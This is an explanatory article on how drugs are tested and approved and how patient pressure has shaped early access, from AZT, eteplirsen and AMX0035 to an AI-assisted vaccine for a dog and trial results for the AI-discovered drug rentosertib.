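# Patient demand and the early release of AI-discovered medical treatments

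## How drugs are approved and where urgent demand meets the process

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Most countries have a similar regulator. The drug's sponsor, the company or institution that develops it and applies for its approval, must supply the evidence. Collecting that evidence from human volunteers takes most of a decade, which is longer than some patients can wait. People with fatal or disabling diseases have pressed regulators for earlier access since at least the first AIDS drugs of the 1980s.

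AI adds to the pressure because it mainly speeds up the beginning of the process. Few AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials so far, as Bilodeau (2026) noted in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, but software can now propose candidates far faster than trials can test them. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a developer of biological drugs, argue that AI may make it much easier to find a promising molecule while doing little to shorten the work of proving that it helps real patients at a tolerable risk. If a disease kills over three years, a trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether the treatment extends their lives, and a side effect that takes eighteen months to develop can't be observed any sooner.

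Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the average path from first idea to launch at 14 years, including 8 to 10 years between the first human dose and FDA approval. Even if AI could find a drug instantly, most of the wait would remain. The stage from first human dose to approval has not been getting steadily shorter either. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, gave its length as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the idle gaps between trials grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Better organisation, perhaps with AI's help, could save some of that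 time, but not the months spent observing what happens to patients.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first test a potential drug in cells and animals to see whether it has the intended effect. According to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a University of Florida teaching resource, these studies are usually small but must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Good results in animals are weak evidence that a treatment will work in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injury, found signs of later human trials for only 20% of them. Of 83 drug therapies whose later history the reviewers could classify, three won approval as new drugs for the injury in question, and four more did so with some qualification. Success rates may be higher in other fields of medicine.

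To begin human trials, the sponsor sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency then has 30 days to let the trial go ahead or put it on hold, according to its patient guide, *Step 3*. The phase sizes and lengths in the table come from the same guide. The pass rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, in which Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023 for the data company Citeline. The average review time is from iMedic's *FDA Single-Trial Drug Approval Pathway*.

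| Stage | Main question | People | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Is there a sign of benefit, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Do patients do better with the drug than without it? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% |
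| FDA review | Does the evidence justify approval? | No new patients | 10 to 12 months | 92% |
| Phase 4 | What appears in wider use? | Several thousand | After approval | Not applicable |

In Phase 1, doctors adjust the dose and watch for side effects. The volunteers are often healthy, although cancer drugs are tested in people with cancer from the start. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients with the disease and has the lowest pass rate of any stage. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, offers an explanation: Phase 1 chiefly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, while Phase 2 tests the underlying idea about the disease. A molecule can be safe and well absorbed but still fail because its target turns out not to matter. The FDA regards Phase 2 studies as too small to show whether a drug is beneficial, so even after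 a good Phase 2 result, that question is left to Phase 3.

Safety monitoring continues after approval because a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000. The FDA can also change its mind about whether a drug works. In 2026 it proposed withdrawing avacopan (Tavneos), which it had approved in 2021 to treat a severe inflammation of the blood vessels. According to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), the agency had concluded that the drug had not been shown to work and that the original application contained false statements.

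Multiplying Chancellor's four rates gives the chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will reach the market: 6.7%, or one in fifteen. Other estimates run to twice that, and the method of counting explains much of the gap. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, got 13.8% when they traced each drug's path and filled in missing trials, and 6.9% from the same records when they multiplied the rates phase by phase. Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average of 14.3% at 18 large companies, but they counted a drug as a success once it won its first approval for anything. Chancellor counts every pairing of a drug with a disease. A drug that wins approval for one cancer and fails in four others is a success on the one count and one success in five on the other. (The FDA's guide has yet another set of rates, undated: 70%, 33% and 25 to 30% for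 the three phases. They disagree sharply with Chancellor's about Phase 3, yet their product is also 6 or 7%.)

A patient who asks for an unproven drug needs to know the odds from its current stage of testing. By Chancellor's figures, a drug entering Phase 2 has about a 14% chance of eventual approval, and a drug entering Phase 3 about 50%. For drugs entering Phase 1, the chance is 19.1% for blood disorders but 5.3% in neurology and 4.7% in cancer, where many of the most desperate patients are. These figures don't exactly measure how often drugs work, because companies also abandon drugs they don't expect to sell, but they show how often drugs that seem promising early are never approved.

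### Why a trial needs a comparison group

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Most people with ALS die within two to five years of their first symptoms, but roughly one in ten lives for a decade or more, and some stop declining for months at a time for no known reason. If fifty patients take a new drug and ten of them have barely worsened a year later, those ten may well credit the drug. But they might have declined just as slowly without it, and examining them individually cannot show whether the drug helped.

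Comparing the fifty with past patients is of limited use, because people who join a trial have to be well enough to travel to it and have already survived long enough to get a diagnosis and find a place. They would probably outlive the average patient even without a drug.

A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning patients to receive either the drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment) or usual care. Slow and fast decliners then tend to be spread evenly across the two groups, as do patients who differ in other ways, including ways nobody has thought to measure. One group can still end up with healthier patients by chance, especially in a small trial, but statisticians can calculate how big a difference in results luck alone is likely to produce. Under the usual convention, a trial counts as positive only if a useless drug would produce a result at least as good less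 than 2.5% of the time.

Under FDA regulations, a trial must separate the drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". Randomisation deals with the first problem. For the other two, sponsors try to keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment, but this can fail. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance for drug companies, gives the example of a drug with an effect so noticeable that patients can guess they are on it, in a trial that measures how far they walk in six minutes. Hope and effort can change how far a person walks, so even a randomised trial of this kind may not count as evidence of effectiveness.

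The FDA sometimes accepts a comparison with patients outside the trial. The disease must follow a well-understood course, the two groups must be very similar, the outcome must be objective, and the effect must be too large for bias to explain. Substantial tumour shrinkage can qualify because it would not have happened without treatment. A modest slowing of ALS would be very unlikely to meet those conditions.

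### What a trial measures

An endpoint is the outcome a trial uses to judge a drug. A clinical endpoint, such as survival time, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is an indirect measure, such as a scan or a blood test, that researchers use to predict a clinical one. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of LDL cholesterol, a fat-carrying particle in the blood. The FDA accepts a fall in LDL cholesterol as a stand-in for a lower risk of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. This makes trials faster, because cholesterol falls within weeks of starting a drug, whereas showing that the drug prevents heart attacks takes years.

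Even when a surrogate tracks a disease, a drug can change the surrogate without treating the disease. Fever accompanies infection, for example, but a pill can bring down a fever and leave the infection untouched. Regulators therefore need to know whether changing the surrogate with a drug changes what happens to the patient, and only trials that measure both can show this. Such trials exist for LDL cholesterol, so the FDA treats it as a validated surrogate and will grant ordinary approval based on it. For many other measures the evidence is thinner, and the agency can say at most that they are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

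### The legal standard

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The requirement dates from the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application. Although the disaster concerned safety, the main change in the 1962 law was that sponsors had to show that a drug did what they claimed. They already had to show that it was safe.

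The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. For decades the FDA took the plural to require two convincing trials. Congress loosened this in 1997 by allowing one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and the agency often used that option for cancers and rare diseases. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, recounts that in February 2026 FDA Commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior agency official, announced that a single trial with confirmatory evidence was now the default. Under the June 2026 draft guidance, confirmatory evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or from approved drugs that work in the same way. If the main trial is highly persuasive, early-phase results may be enough confirmation.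 AJMC observed that the change will matter most for common diseases, because drugs for cancers and rare diseases were already more likely to be approved on a single trial.

Substantial evidence of effectiveness does not guarantee approval, since the FDA must still weigh the benefit against the harm.

### Getting a drug before full proof

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a sponsor sell a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The sponsor must then complete a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

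Compassionate use, which the FDA calls expanded access, is treatment with an unapproved drug outside a trial. It requires the regulator's permission and a sponsor willing to supply the drug.

Right-to-try laws let patients take unapproved drugs without the FDA's permission if the sponsor agrees to supply them. Many US states passed such laws before Congress enacted a federal one in 2018. The federal law covers drugs that have completed Phase 1.

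Accelerated approval puts a drug on the market for every eligible patient. The sponsor must still meet the substantial-evidence standard, but does so by proving an effect on a surrogate endpoint. Compassionate use and right to try instead give patients access while the drug is still experimental, possibly after only a Phase 1 trial.

### What "AI-discovered" can mean

People apply the label "AI-discovered" to drugs with different histories. AI may have chosen the biological target, which is the protein or process in the body that the drug acts on. It may have designed the molecule, often for a target biologists already knew. Or it may have matched an existing drug to a new disease. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, examined AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies and found that the largest share used AI to design the molecule. Fewer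 used it to find the target, and a handful used it for both.

Rentosertib, a pill for a scarring lung disease, belongs to that handful because its developers credit AI with both the target and the molecule. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, acts on a target that was already known. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the company's research head has resisted calling it the first AI drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which describes both cases, notes that there is no agreed standard for what counts as an AI drug.

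A regulator has to ask how a treatment was discovered, because that affects what still needs to be shown. If AI designed a molecule for a familiar target, earlier drugs may already have shown that acting on the target helps patients, so the main doubt is about the new compound. If AI chose the target, the underlying idea may never have been tested in people. An old drug matched to a new disease already has a safety record, but no proof that it works for the new purpose.

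Whether the FDA has approved an AI-discovered drug depends on whether the term includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use. By November 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to the tracker, with a decision on zasocitinib due in early 2027. But in February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved it for that use in hospitalised adults in 2022, after randomised trials.

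## Weighing what patients ask for: AIDS, Duchenne, ALS and self-designed treatments

People who want an unproven drug can press the FDA for it in several ways. The agency sometimes calls an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that votes in public on a drug application. Patients can speak before the vote, though the FDA doesn't have to follow the result. They can also ask members of Congress to question the agency's officials, protest, talk to reporters or sue. The courts have been the least receptive. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the Abigail Alliance, a patient group, that terminally ill people have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed Phase 1. Right-to-try campaigners later took the idea to state legislatures.

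Patients can tell a regulator some things it can't learn anywhere else. A man with ALS may care more about being able to swallow than about how far he can walk, and a trial that measured only walking would miss what matters to him. Patients also have the best claim to say how much risk a benefit is worth, since they will bear the consequences. But their testimony is poor evidence that a drug works, because a single patient has no comparison group.

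Patients who testified about natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, addressed the right question, which was whether its benefit was worth a small risk of death. Its makers had suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, because a few patients had developed a brain infection that is often fatal. Randomised trials had already found that the drug cut relapses by about two-thirds, but whether that justified the risk was still open. At a committee meeting in March 2006, patient after patient said that it did. The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back, and the FDA agreed, with strict monitoring.

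Researchers can also measure such preferences instead of relying on the people who choose to speak publicly. In a patient-preference study, participants judge hypothetical treatments with different benefits and risks, and analysts use the answers to estimate how much extra risk participants would accept for a particular benefit. Holly Peay and colleagues did this in 2014 with 119 parents and other caregivers of people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. The caregivers cared most about slowing the loss of muscle function, and many would have accepted serious risks for a drug that did this, even if it neither cured the disease nor lengthened life.

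Those answers are conditional, because the survey told people what each imaginary drug would do. A mother who would accept a risk of dangerous bleeding for a drug that preserves her son's strength has not accepted it for a drug that does nothing. The FDA can use her answer to decide how much risk a given benefit justifies, but it still needs a trial to find out whether the drug has that benefit.

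### AZT and the campaign for faster trials

In the mid-1980s, most people with AIDS died within about two years of diagnosis, and doctors had no drug that acted on HIV, the virus that causes it. AZT (zidovudine), which blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, was the first such drug to reach a large trial. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes how researchers randomly assigned 282 people with AIDS or an advanced related illness to AZT or a placebo. They planned to treat everyone for 24 weeks but ended the trial when only 27 people had completed treatment, because the difference in deaths between the groups was already so large. A companion paper, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), reports the side effects.

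| Outcome | AZT (145 people) | Placebo (137 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 19 |
| People with opportunistic infections | 24 | 45 |
| Severe anaemia | 24% | 4% |
| Repeated blood transfusions | 21% | 4% |

The researchers then offered AZT to everyone in the trial, as the AIDS physician Joseph Sonnabend recalled in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987.

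Without the placebo group, doctors would have seen one death among people taking a drug that made many of them badly anaemic, and they could have argued for years about whether those patients had been unusually healthy to begin with. But nineteen people had died while taking a placebo, and many people with AIDS concluded that nobody should be asked to risk dying on a placebo again.

The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* described AIDS patients who could not tolerate AZT or could not afford it, at up to $800 a month. They could try to join a trial of another treatment, get an experimental drug through one of the few programmes the FDA allowed, or buy drugs on an underground market. ACT UP, an activist group founded in New York in 1987, wanted the FDA to expand legal access to experimental treatments. In October 1988 about 1,500 of its supporters surrounded the agency's headquarters in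 Maryland.

WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) reports that the organisers gave demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and the approval process. The organisers insisted that they still wanted evidence of safety and efficacy: "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker." They also wanted to abolish placebo trials for AIDS drugs and test each new drug against an existing drug or another experimental one.

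The case for trials without placebos is good when a proven treatment exists, because a placebo then deprives people of something known to help. The case is much weaker when no proven treatment exists, because if two experimental drugs produce the same results, both may work or both may be useless, and the trial cannot show which.

According to Yandell's *Picking Up the Pace*, the FDA announced a week after the protest that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on Phase 2 results. Officials had been drafting the change before the demonstrators arrived, so the protest was not the only cause. Meanwhile, activists turned from slogans to trial design. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989), which the group took to an international AIDS conference in Montreal, had chapters on new kinds of trial and on a "parallel track", which would give the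 experimental drug to people who could not join a trial while the trial went on.

That June, Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, endorsed the idea. The first drug released this way was ddI (didanosine). From the autumn of 1989 its maker, Bristol-Myers, supplied it free to people who could not take AZT or no longer benefited from it. More than 20,000 people had received it by the time the FDA approved it in 1991.

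The programme gave people who had no other treatment a drug that turned out to be useful, but doctors learned very little about the drug from it. In March 1990 Gina Kolata reported in the New York Times that about 290 of the 8,000 people then on the programme had died, compared with 2 of 700 in the formal trials. ddI may have been more dangerous in people who were very ill, or those people may simply have been closer to death. Everyone on the programme took the drug, so there was no untreated group to show which explanation was right.

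### Concorde, saquinavir and second thoughts

If AZT kept very sick people alive, it seemed reasonable that it would do more good if people started it before they had symptoms. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reported an American trial of this idea in symptom-free people with low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. After about a year, 33 of the 428 people on placebo had progressed to AIDS, compared with 11 in the slightly larger group on a low dose of AZT. The researchers stopped the trial, and the FDA widened the drug's approval.

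British, Irish and French researchers kept a similar trial going. *Concorde* (1994) reported on 1,749 symptom-free people, half of whom started AZT at once while the other half took a placebo until they became ill or their CD4 counts stayed low. After about three years, starting early had made no difference. In the immediate group, 176 of 877 people had died or developed AIDS, compared with 171 of 872 in the deferred group (Geffen and Low, 2017, *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*). HIV soon became resistant to AZT taken alone, so for people who started early, the drug had often stopped helping by the time they needed it. The 1987 trial was too short to reveal this, although the CD4 counts of its patients with AIDS gave a hint, rising on AZT and then falling back to where they started after twelve weeks.

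Concorde was unsettling because CD4 counts improved in the immediate group but outcomes did not. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet noted this mismatch, which cast doubt on the counts as a way of judging drugs. A patient in that group could have sincerely told an advisory committee that their blood test improved after they started treatment. Only a comparison with people on placebo, who had worse test results but fared just as well, could show whether the improvement mattered. If ACT UP's ban on placebos had applied in Europe, people without symptoms might have gone on taking a toxic drug too early for years longer.

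By then some activists had changed their minds about speed. In 1994 Hoffmann-La Roche was preparing to seek early approval, based on blood tests, for saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. The Treatment Action Group, founded two years earlier by people who had left ACT UP, wrote to the FDA asking it not to grant approval too quickly. Its members had watched several drugs reach the market without anyone learning how best to use them, and they proposed a simple trial in about 18,000 people that would count illness and deaths. Other AIDS groups were furious. They argued that people were dying and that the FDA had only just begun to move at the speed activists had fought for.

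Neither side was plainly right. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 for use with other drugs, without the large trial, and later studies found that adding it reduced illness and death. Waiting for a trial as large as the Treatment Action Group wanted would have been a serious mistake if it had delayed all protease inhibitors, because combinations that included them turned HIV into a condition people could live with. But the group was right to worry about how little anyone knew about saquinavir. The body absorbed so little of the first version that the drug was much weaker than two rivals the FDA approved three months later.

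The activists' lasting contribution was to trial design and the rules for access. They were right that people who would die before a trial ended had a claim to the drug in the meantime, and that researchers should test AIDS drugs in the range of people who would use them. Some of them became less hostile to placebos and less confident that faster was always better. Mark Harrington, a founder of the Treatment Action Group, later co-wrote an article in The Lancet urging doctors to hold off treatment until it was clearly needed. Geffen and Low show that activists stayed divided over when to start treatment for another fifteen years. One of them, Simon Collins, complained that expert guidelines had been "wrong on this question more often than they have been right". Although the advocates of early treatment had been wrong about AZT, a large randomised trial settled the question in 2015 in favour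 of starting at once with modern combinations.

### Eteplirsen: twelve boys and a divided agency

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres from damage. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen helps cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene and make a shortened form of the protein. It suits about 13% of patients.

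Sarepta's main evidence came from a trial in twelve boys. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all twelve received the drug. At 24 weeks the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they could walk in six minutes. The company then compared the twelve with thirteen untreated boys from European patient registries and reported that after three years the treated boys could walk 151 metres farther. FDA reviewers were not persuaded. Effort affects the walking test, and the treated boys all knew they were on the drug.

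When the advisory committee met in April 2016, hundreds of people came to support eteplirsen and more than fifty spoke. Parents described sons who were still walking at an age when other boys with the disease had stopped. But the committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the comparison with untreated boys did not establish that the drug worked. It also voted 7 to 6 against the narrower claim that the drug raised dystrophin enough to be reasonably likely to help. After more than three years on eteplirsen, the boys' muscle contained an average of 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin.

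Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled her own reviewers to approve eteplirsen. She argued that even a very small amount of dystrophin might matter in a disease where patients have almost none. Ellis Unger, the senior official who had recommended rejection, appealed to the commissioner. He called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo" and warned that approving it would give families false hope and expose them to hardship and risk. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and in September 2016 the agency granted accelerated approval on condition that Sarepta run a further trial. The European Medicines Agency refused the drug two years later.

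The dispute was about whether eteplirsen worked. Its risks were hardly contested, because it had caused few serious side effects and the reviewers did not doubt that parents would accept them. The parents' accounts of its benefits had the same weakness as the comparison with the registries, because some boys with Duchenne keep walking longer than others without any drug. The hearing showed clearly how much families wanted eteplirsen, but the FDA had little reason to doubt that beforehand.

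### AMX0035: approval with a promise to withdraw

The ALS drug AMX0035 had firmer evidence behind it, because its sponsor, Amylyx, had a randomised trial with a placebo group. The trial enrolled 137 people and scored their ability to speak, swallow, climb stairs and so on using a 48-point scale. People on the drug lost 1.24 points a month and people on placebo lost 1.66, a difference of a little over two points over 24 weeks. If AMX0035 did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about three trials in a hundred. The FDA generally wanted stronger evidence than that from a single trial.

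Patients did not want to wait for the second trial, which was already under way. ALS groups collected more than 50,000 signatures on a petition, and members of Congress took up the cause. In March 2022, the FDA's advisory committee voted 6 to 4 that the data did not establish that the drug worked.

In September the agency took the unusual step of calling the committee back, and it asked a different question. In March the members had voted on whether the trial and its follow-up study showed that AMX0035 was effective. This time the FDA asked whether the evidence was sufficient for approval and told them they could consider the severity of ALS, the lack of good treatments and the fact that a larger trial was running. During the meeting a senior FDA official, Billy Dunn, asked Amylyx whether it would withdraw the drug if that trial failed, and one of the company's chief executives said it would.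 The committee voted 7 to 2 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug, as Relyvrio, at the end of the month.

The larger trial followed 664 people for 48 weeks. In March 2024 Amylyx announced that those on the drug had declined as fast as those on placebo, and in April it said it would take the drug off the market.

AMX0035 appears not to work, but that alone does not make the FDA's decision to approve it unreasonable. A person with ALS who waited for the second trial would have lost function that no later drug could restore. The known harms were mostly stomach upsets, and patients had said clearly that they would accept those for a modest chance of slowing the disease. However, the list price was about $158,000 a year, and thousands of people spent some of their remaining time on a treatment that did nothing for them. The September question at least let committee members consider urgency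 openly, rather than express it by calling weak evidence strong. But the plan depended on a larger trial that was already well advanced and on a company that kept its word.

### Who pays for the testimony

The ALS Association campaigned for AMX0035 and had also helped to pay for its development. Its $2.2 million contribution came from the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 craze in which people poured iced water over themselves for charity. More often, companies fund patient groups. In a 2017 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Matthew McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient groups. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39% had a current or former industry executive on the board.

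The effect of the money is less clear. Alice Fabbri and colleagues pooled the research in a 2020 BMJ paper and found that industry-funded groups tended to take positions favourable to their sponsors, although only a few studies had examined this. Funding might change what a group says, or companies might choose to fund groups that already agree with them. Matthew Abola and Vinay Prasad studied the people who spoke at meetings of the FDA's cancer drug committee between 2009 and 2014. About three in ten had a financial tie to the sponsor, often because it had paid for their travel. More than nine in ten speakers supported approval, so most supporters had no such tie.

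Patients can fairly reply that industry money does not make their judgment of risk wrong. A father may still know exactly what dangers he would accept for his son even if a company paid his hotel bill, and many people with a fatal disease could not afford to attend a hearing without such help. If the FDA ignored everyone who had a sponsor's support, it would hear mainly from the well-off and the healthy. Researchers who run trials and doctors who sit on committees take industry money too.

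That reply defends what each speaker says, but it does less to show that the speakers are a fair sample of patients. A company has no reason to fly in someone who got worse on its drug or who would rather wait for better evidence, and people who have died can't come. A regulator who hears forty speakers in favour learns that some patients would accept the risk, but not how many. A preference study that recruits people regardless of their views can give a better estimate of that number, although patient groups and companies often pay for those studies too. The Duchenne survey itself came out of work with the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy. The sensible course is to require speakers to disclose who paid them and to take seriously what they say about the outcomes and risks that matter to them.

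### Patients who arrive with their own treatment

In each of these cases, patients were asking for something a company had made. AI now lets some people design treatments themselves, and the best-known example so far is a treatment for a dog.

Paul Conyngham, a Sydney engineer with long experience in machine learning but no medical training, learned in 2024 that his dog Rosie had mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy failed. *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* (Ma, 2026) reports that ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy and pointed Conyngham to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales. He paid the centre to read the tumour's DNA, then used ChatGPT and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to look for mutated proteins that a drug might target. One existing drug looked promising,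 but its maker would not supply it.

Conyngham turned instead to a personalised vaccine. This kind of vaccine uses mRNA to carry instructions for protein fragments found only on the tumour. The patient's cells make the fragments, and the immune system learns to attack any cell that carries them. AI contributed to the design by helping Conyngham choose the targets. University scientists did the sequencing, and Pall Thordarson's laboratory at the university made the vaccine in less than two months. Rosie had a first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February 2026. Dawn's *Tech entrepreneur develops AI-designed mRNA vaccine to save dog dying of cancer* reported that one tumour had halved in size. Conyngham put the shrinkage at about 75%, and said that within weeks Rosie was well enough to jump a fence after a rabbit.

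Rosie was also receiving another cancer drug. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) identifies it as a PD-1 inhibitor, a type of immunotherapy that stops tumours from switching off the immune cells that would attack them. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist and biotechnology founder, argued there that this drug was the likeliest reason for the improvement. Thordarson conceded to Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, that it is difficult to tell which treatment did more. (Conyngham says a chatbot suggested the PD-1 inhibitor as well, so AI may deserve some credit either way.)

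Even if the vaccine did help, the AI-chosen targets may not have been the reason. Steven Lin, a cancer doctor at MD Anderson in Texas, told Roberts about research in which ordinary Covid-19 mRNA vaccines made tumours more sensitive to this class of drug. If that is what happened here, almost any mRNA might have had the same effect. The oncologist Justin Stebbing also pointed out, in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), that mast cell tumours can behave unpredictably without treatment. Because there was only one dog and it received two treatments at once, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

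One large tumour did not respond. In April 2026 Conyngham announced that he had finished designing a second vaccine, aimed at "the last 25%". *Launching with a $4 million Seed round led by Founders Fund* (2026), a later press release from Gamgee, the company he went on to found, gives a more favourable account, saying that Rosie entered remission and that the cancer came back after a further operation. By August Rosie had died, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026). Conyngham blamed the time it took to make the next vaccine, which may be right but assumes that the vaccine would have worked.

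Long before then, the story had led to an argument about human medicine. Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) reports that Martin Smith, who led the sequencing, asked why this was not offered to everyone with cancer if it could be done for a dog. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Conyngham's work to a large online audience, and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised it at a Senate hearing. Peltan objected that the field needed Phase 3 results before anyone accused regulators of blocking a life-saving treatment.

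Those results came seven months later, for a different vaccine. Merck and Moderna had tested a personalised mRNA vaccine in people who had undergone surgery for high-risk melanoma, a skin cancer. *These Melanoma Patients Got a Vaccine Made for Their Own Tumors* (Cara, 2026) explains that one group received the vaccine with a standard immunotherapy drug, also a PD-1 inhibitor, and the other received the drug alone. Because both groups took the drug, a difference between them could be attributed to the vaccine. Rosie's treatment lacked this comparison. *World-first personalised therapeutic cancer vaccine cuts risk of melanoma recurrence* (University of Sydney, 2026) reports that the vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42%.

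So Conyngham was right that personalised cancer vaccines can work, at least in one human cancer. A regulator still cannot tell from the melanoma trial whether his worked, or what to say to a patient who brings a design for a vaccine that nobody has received. But the trial does suggest how to test such treatments. Each participant received a different vaccine, so the researchers tested the method of choosing targets and making the product. Gamgee could test its own method in a similar comparison. Its first study, planned for 30 dogs with more than 300 on the waiting list, is more modest. Thordarson says it aims to find out whether the treatment can be delivered safely and consistently.

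## What an AI origin says about whether a drug works

So far there is little sign that an AI-discovered drug is more likely to work than an ordinary drug at the same stage, though a patient who wants one before its trials finish might argue otherwise. AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, more often than other drugs. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, they have done about as well as other drugs. The numbers are small, though, and the drugs were discovered with software several years older than today's.

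### Rentosertib: a promising result in 71 people

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib, used one AI program to search biological data and published research for proteins that might drive the scarring. The company chose an enzyme called TNIK, and a second program generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), the work took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then raised no major safety concerns.

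In June 2025, Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital and colleagues published the first results in patients in Nature Medicine. They ran a Phase 2a trial, a small early study mainly of safety. At 22 sites in China, they randomly assigned 71 people with IPF to a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who was taking what. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

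Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 people who took 60 mg once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo, which show roughly how far each average might be from the true value.

A regulator needs to know the gap between the two groups, which was 118.7 mL. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the true gap between slightly below zero and almost 250 mL, so the drug may help a great deal, a little or, just possibly, not at all. If the drug did nothing, luck would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 3% to 4% of the time, slightly above the usual 2.5% threshold. The trial also tested three doses, which raised the chance that at least one would look good by luck.

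The other two doses make the result harder to interpret. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that neither produced a meaningful improvement. Yet one of them, 30 mg twice a day, adds up to the same daily total as the dose that did best, 60 mg once a day. Rentosertib may have to reach a high peak in the blood to work, or the better result at 60 mg once a day may have been due to chance.

Measurement error could also matter in groups this small. Two patients, one of them on placebo, had lung capacity readings that differed by more than 600 mL between two tests before treatment. In a group of 17, an error of 600 mL in one person shifts the average by about 35 mL. Insilico sensibly repeated the analysis without those two patients, but data from 35 people are still less informative than data from several hundred.

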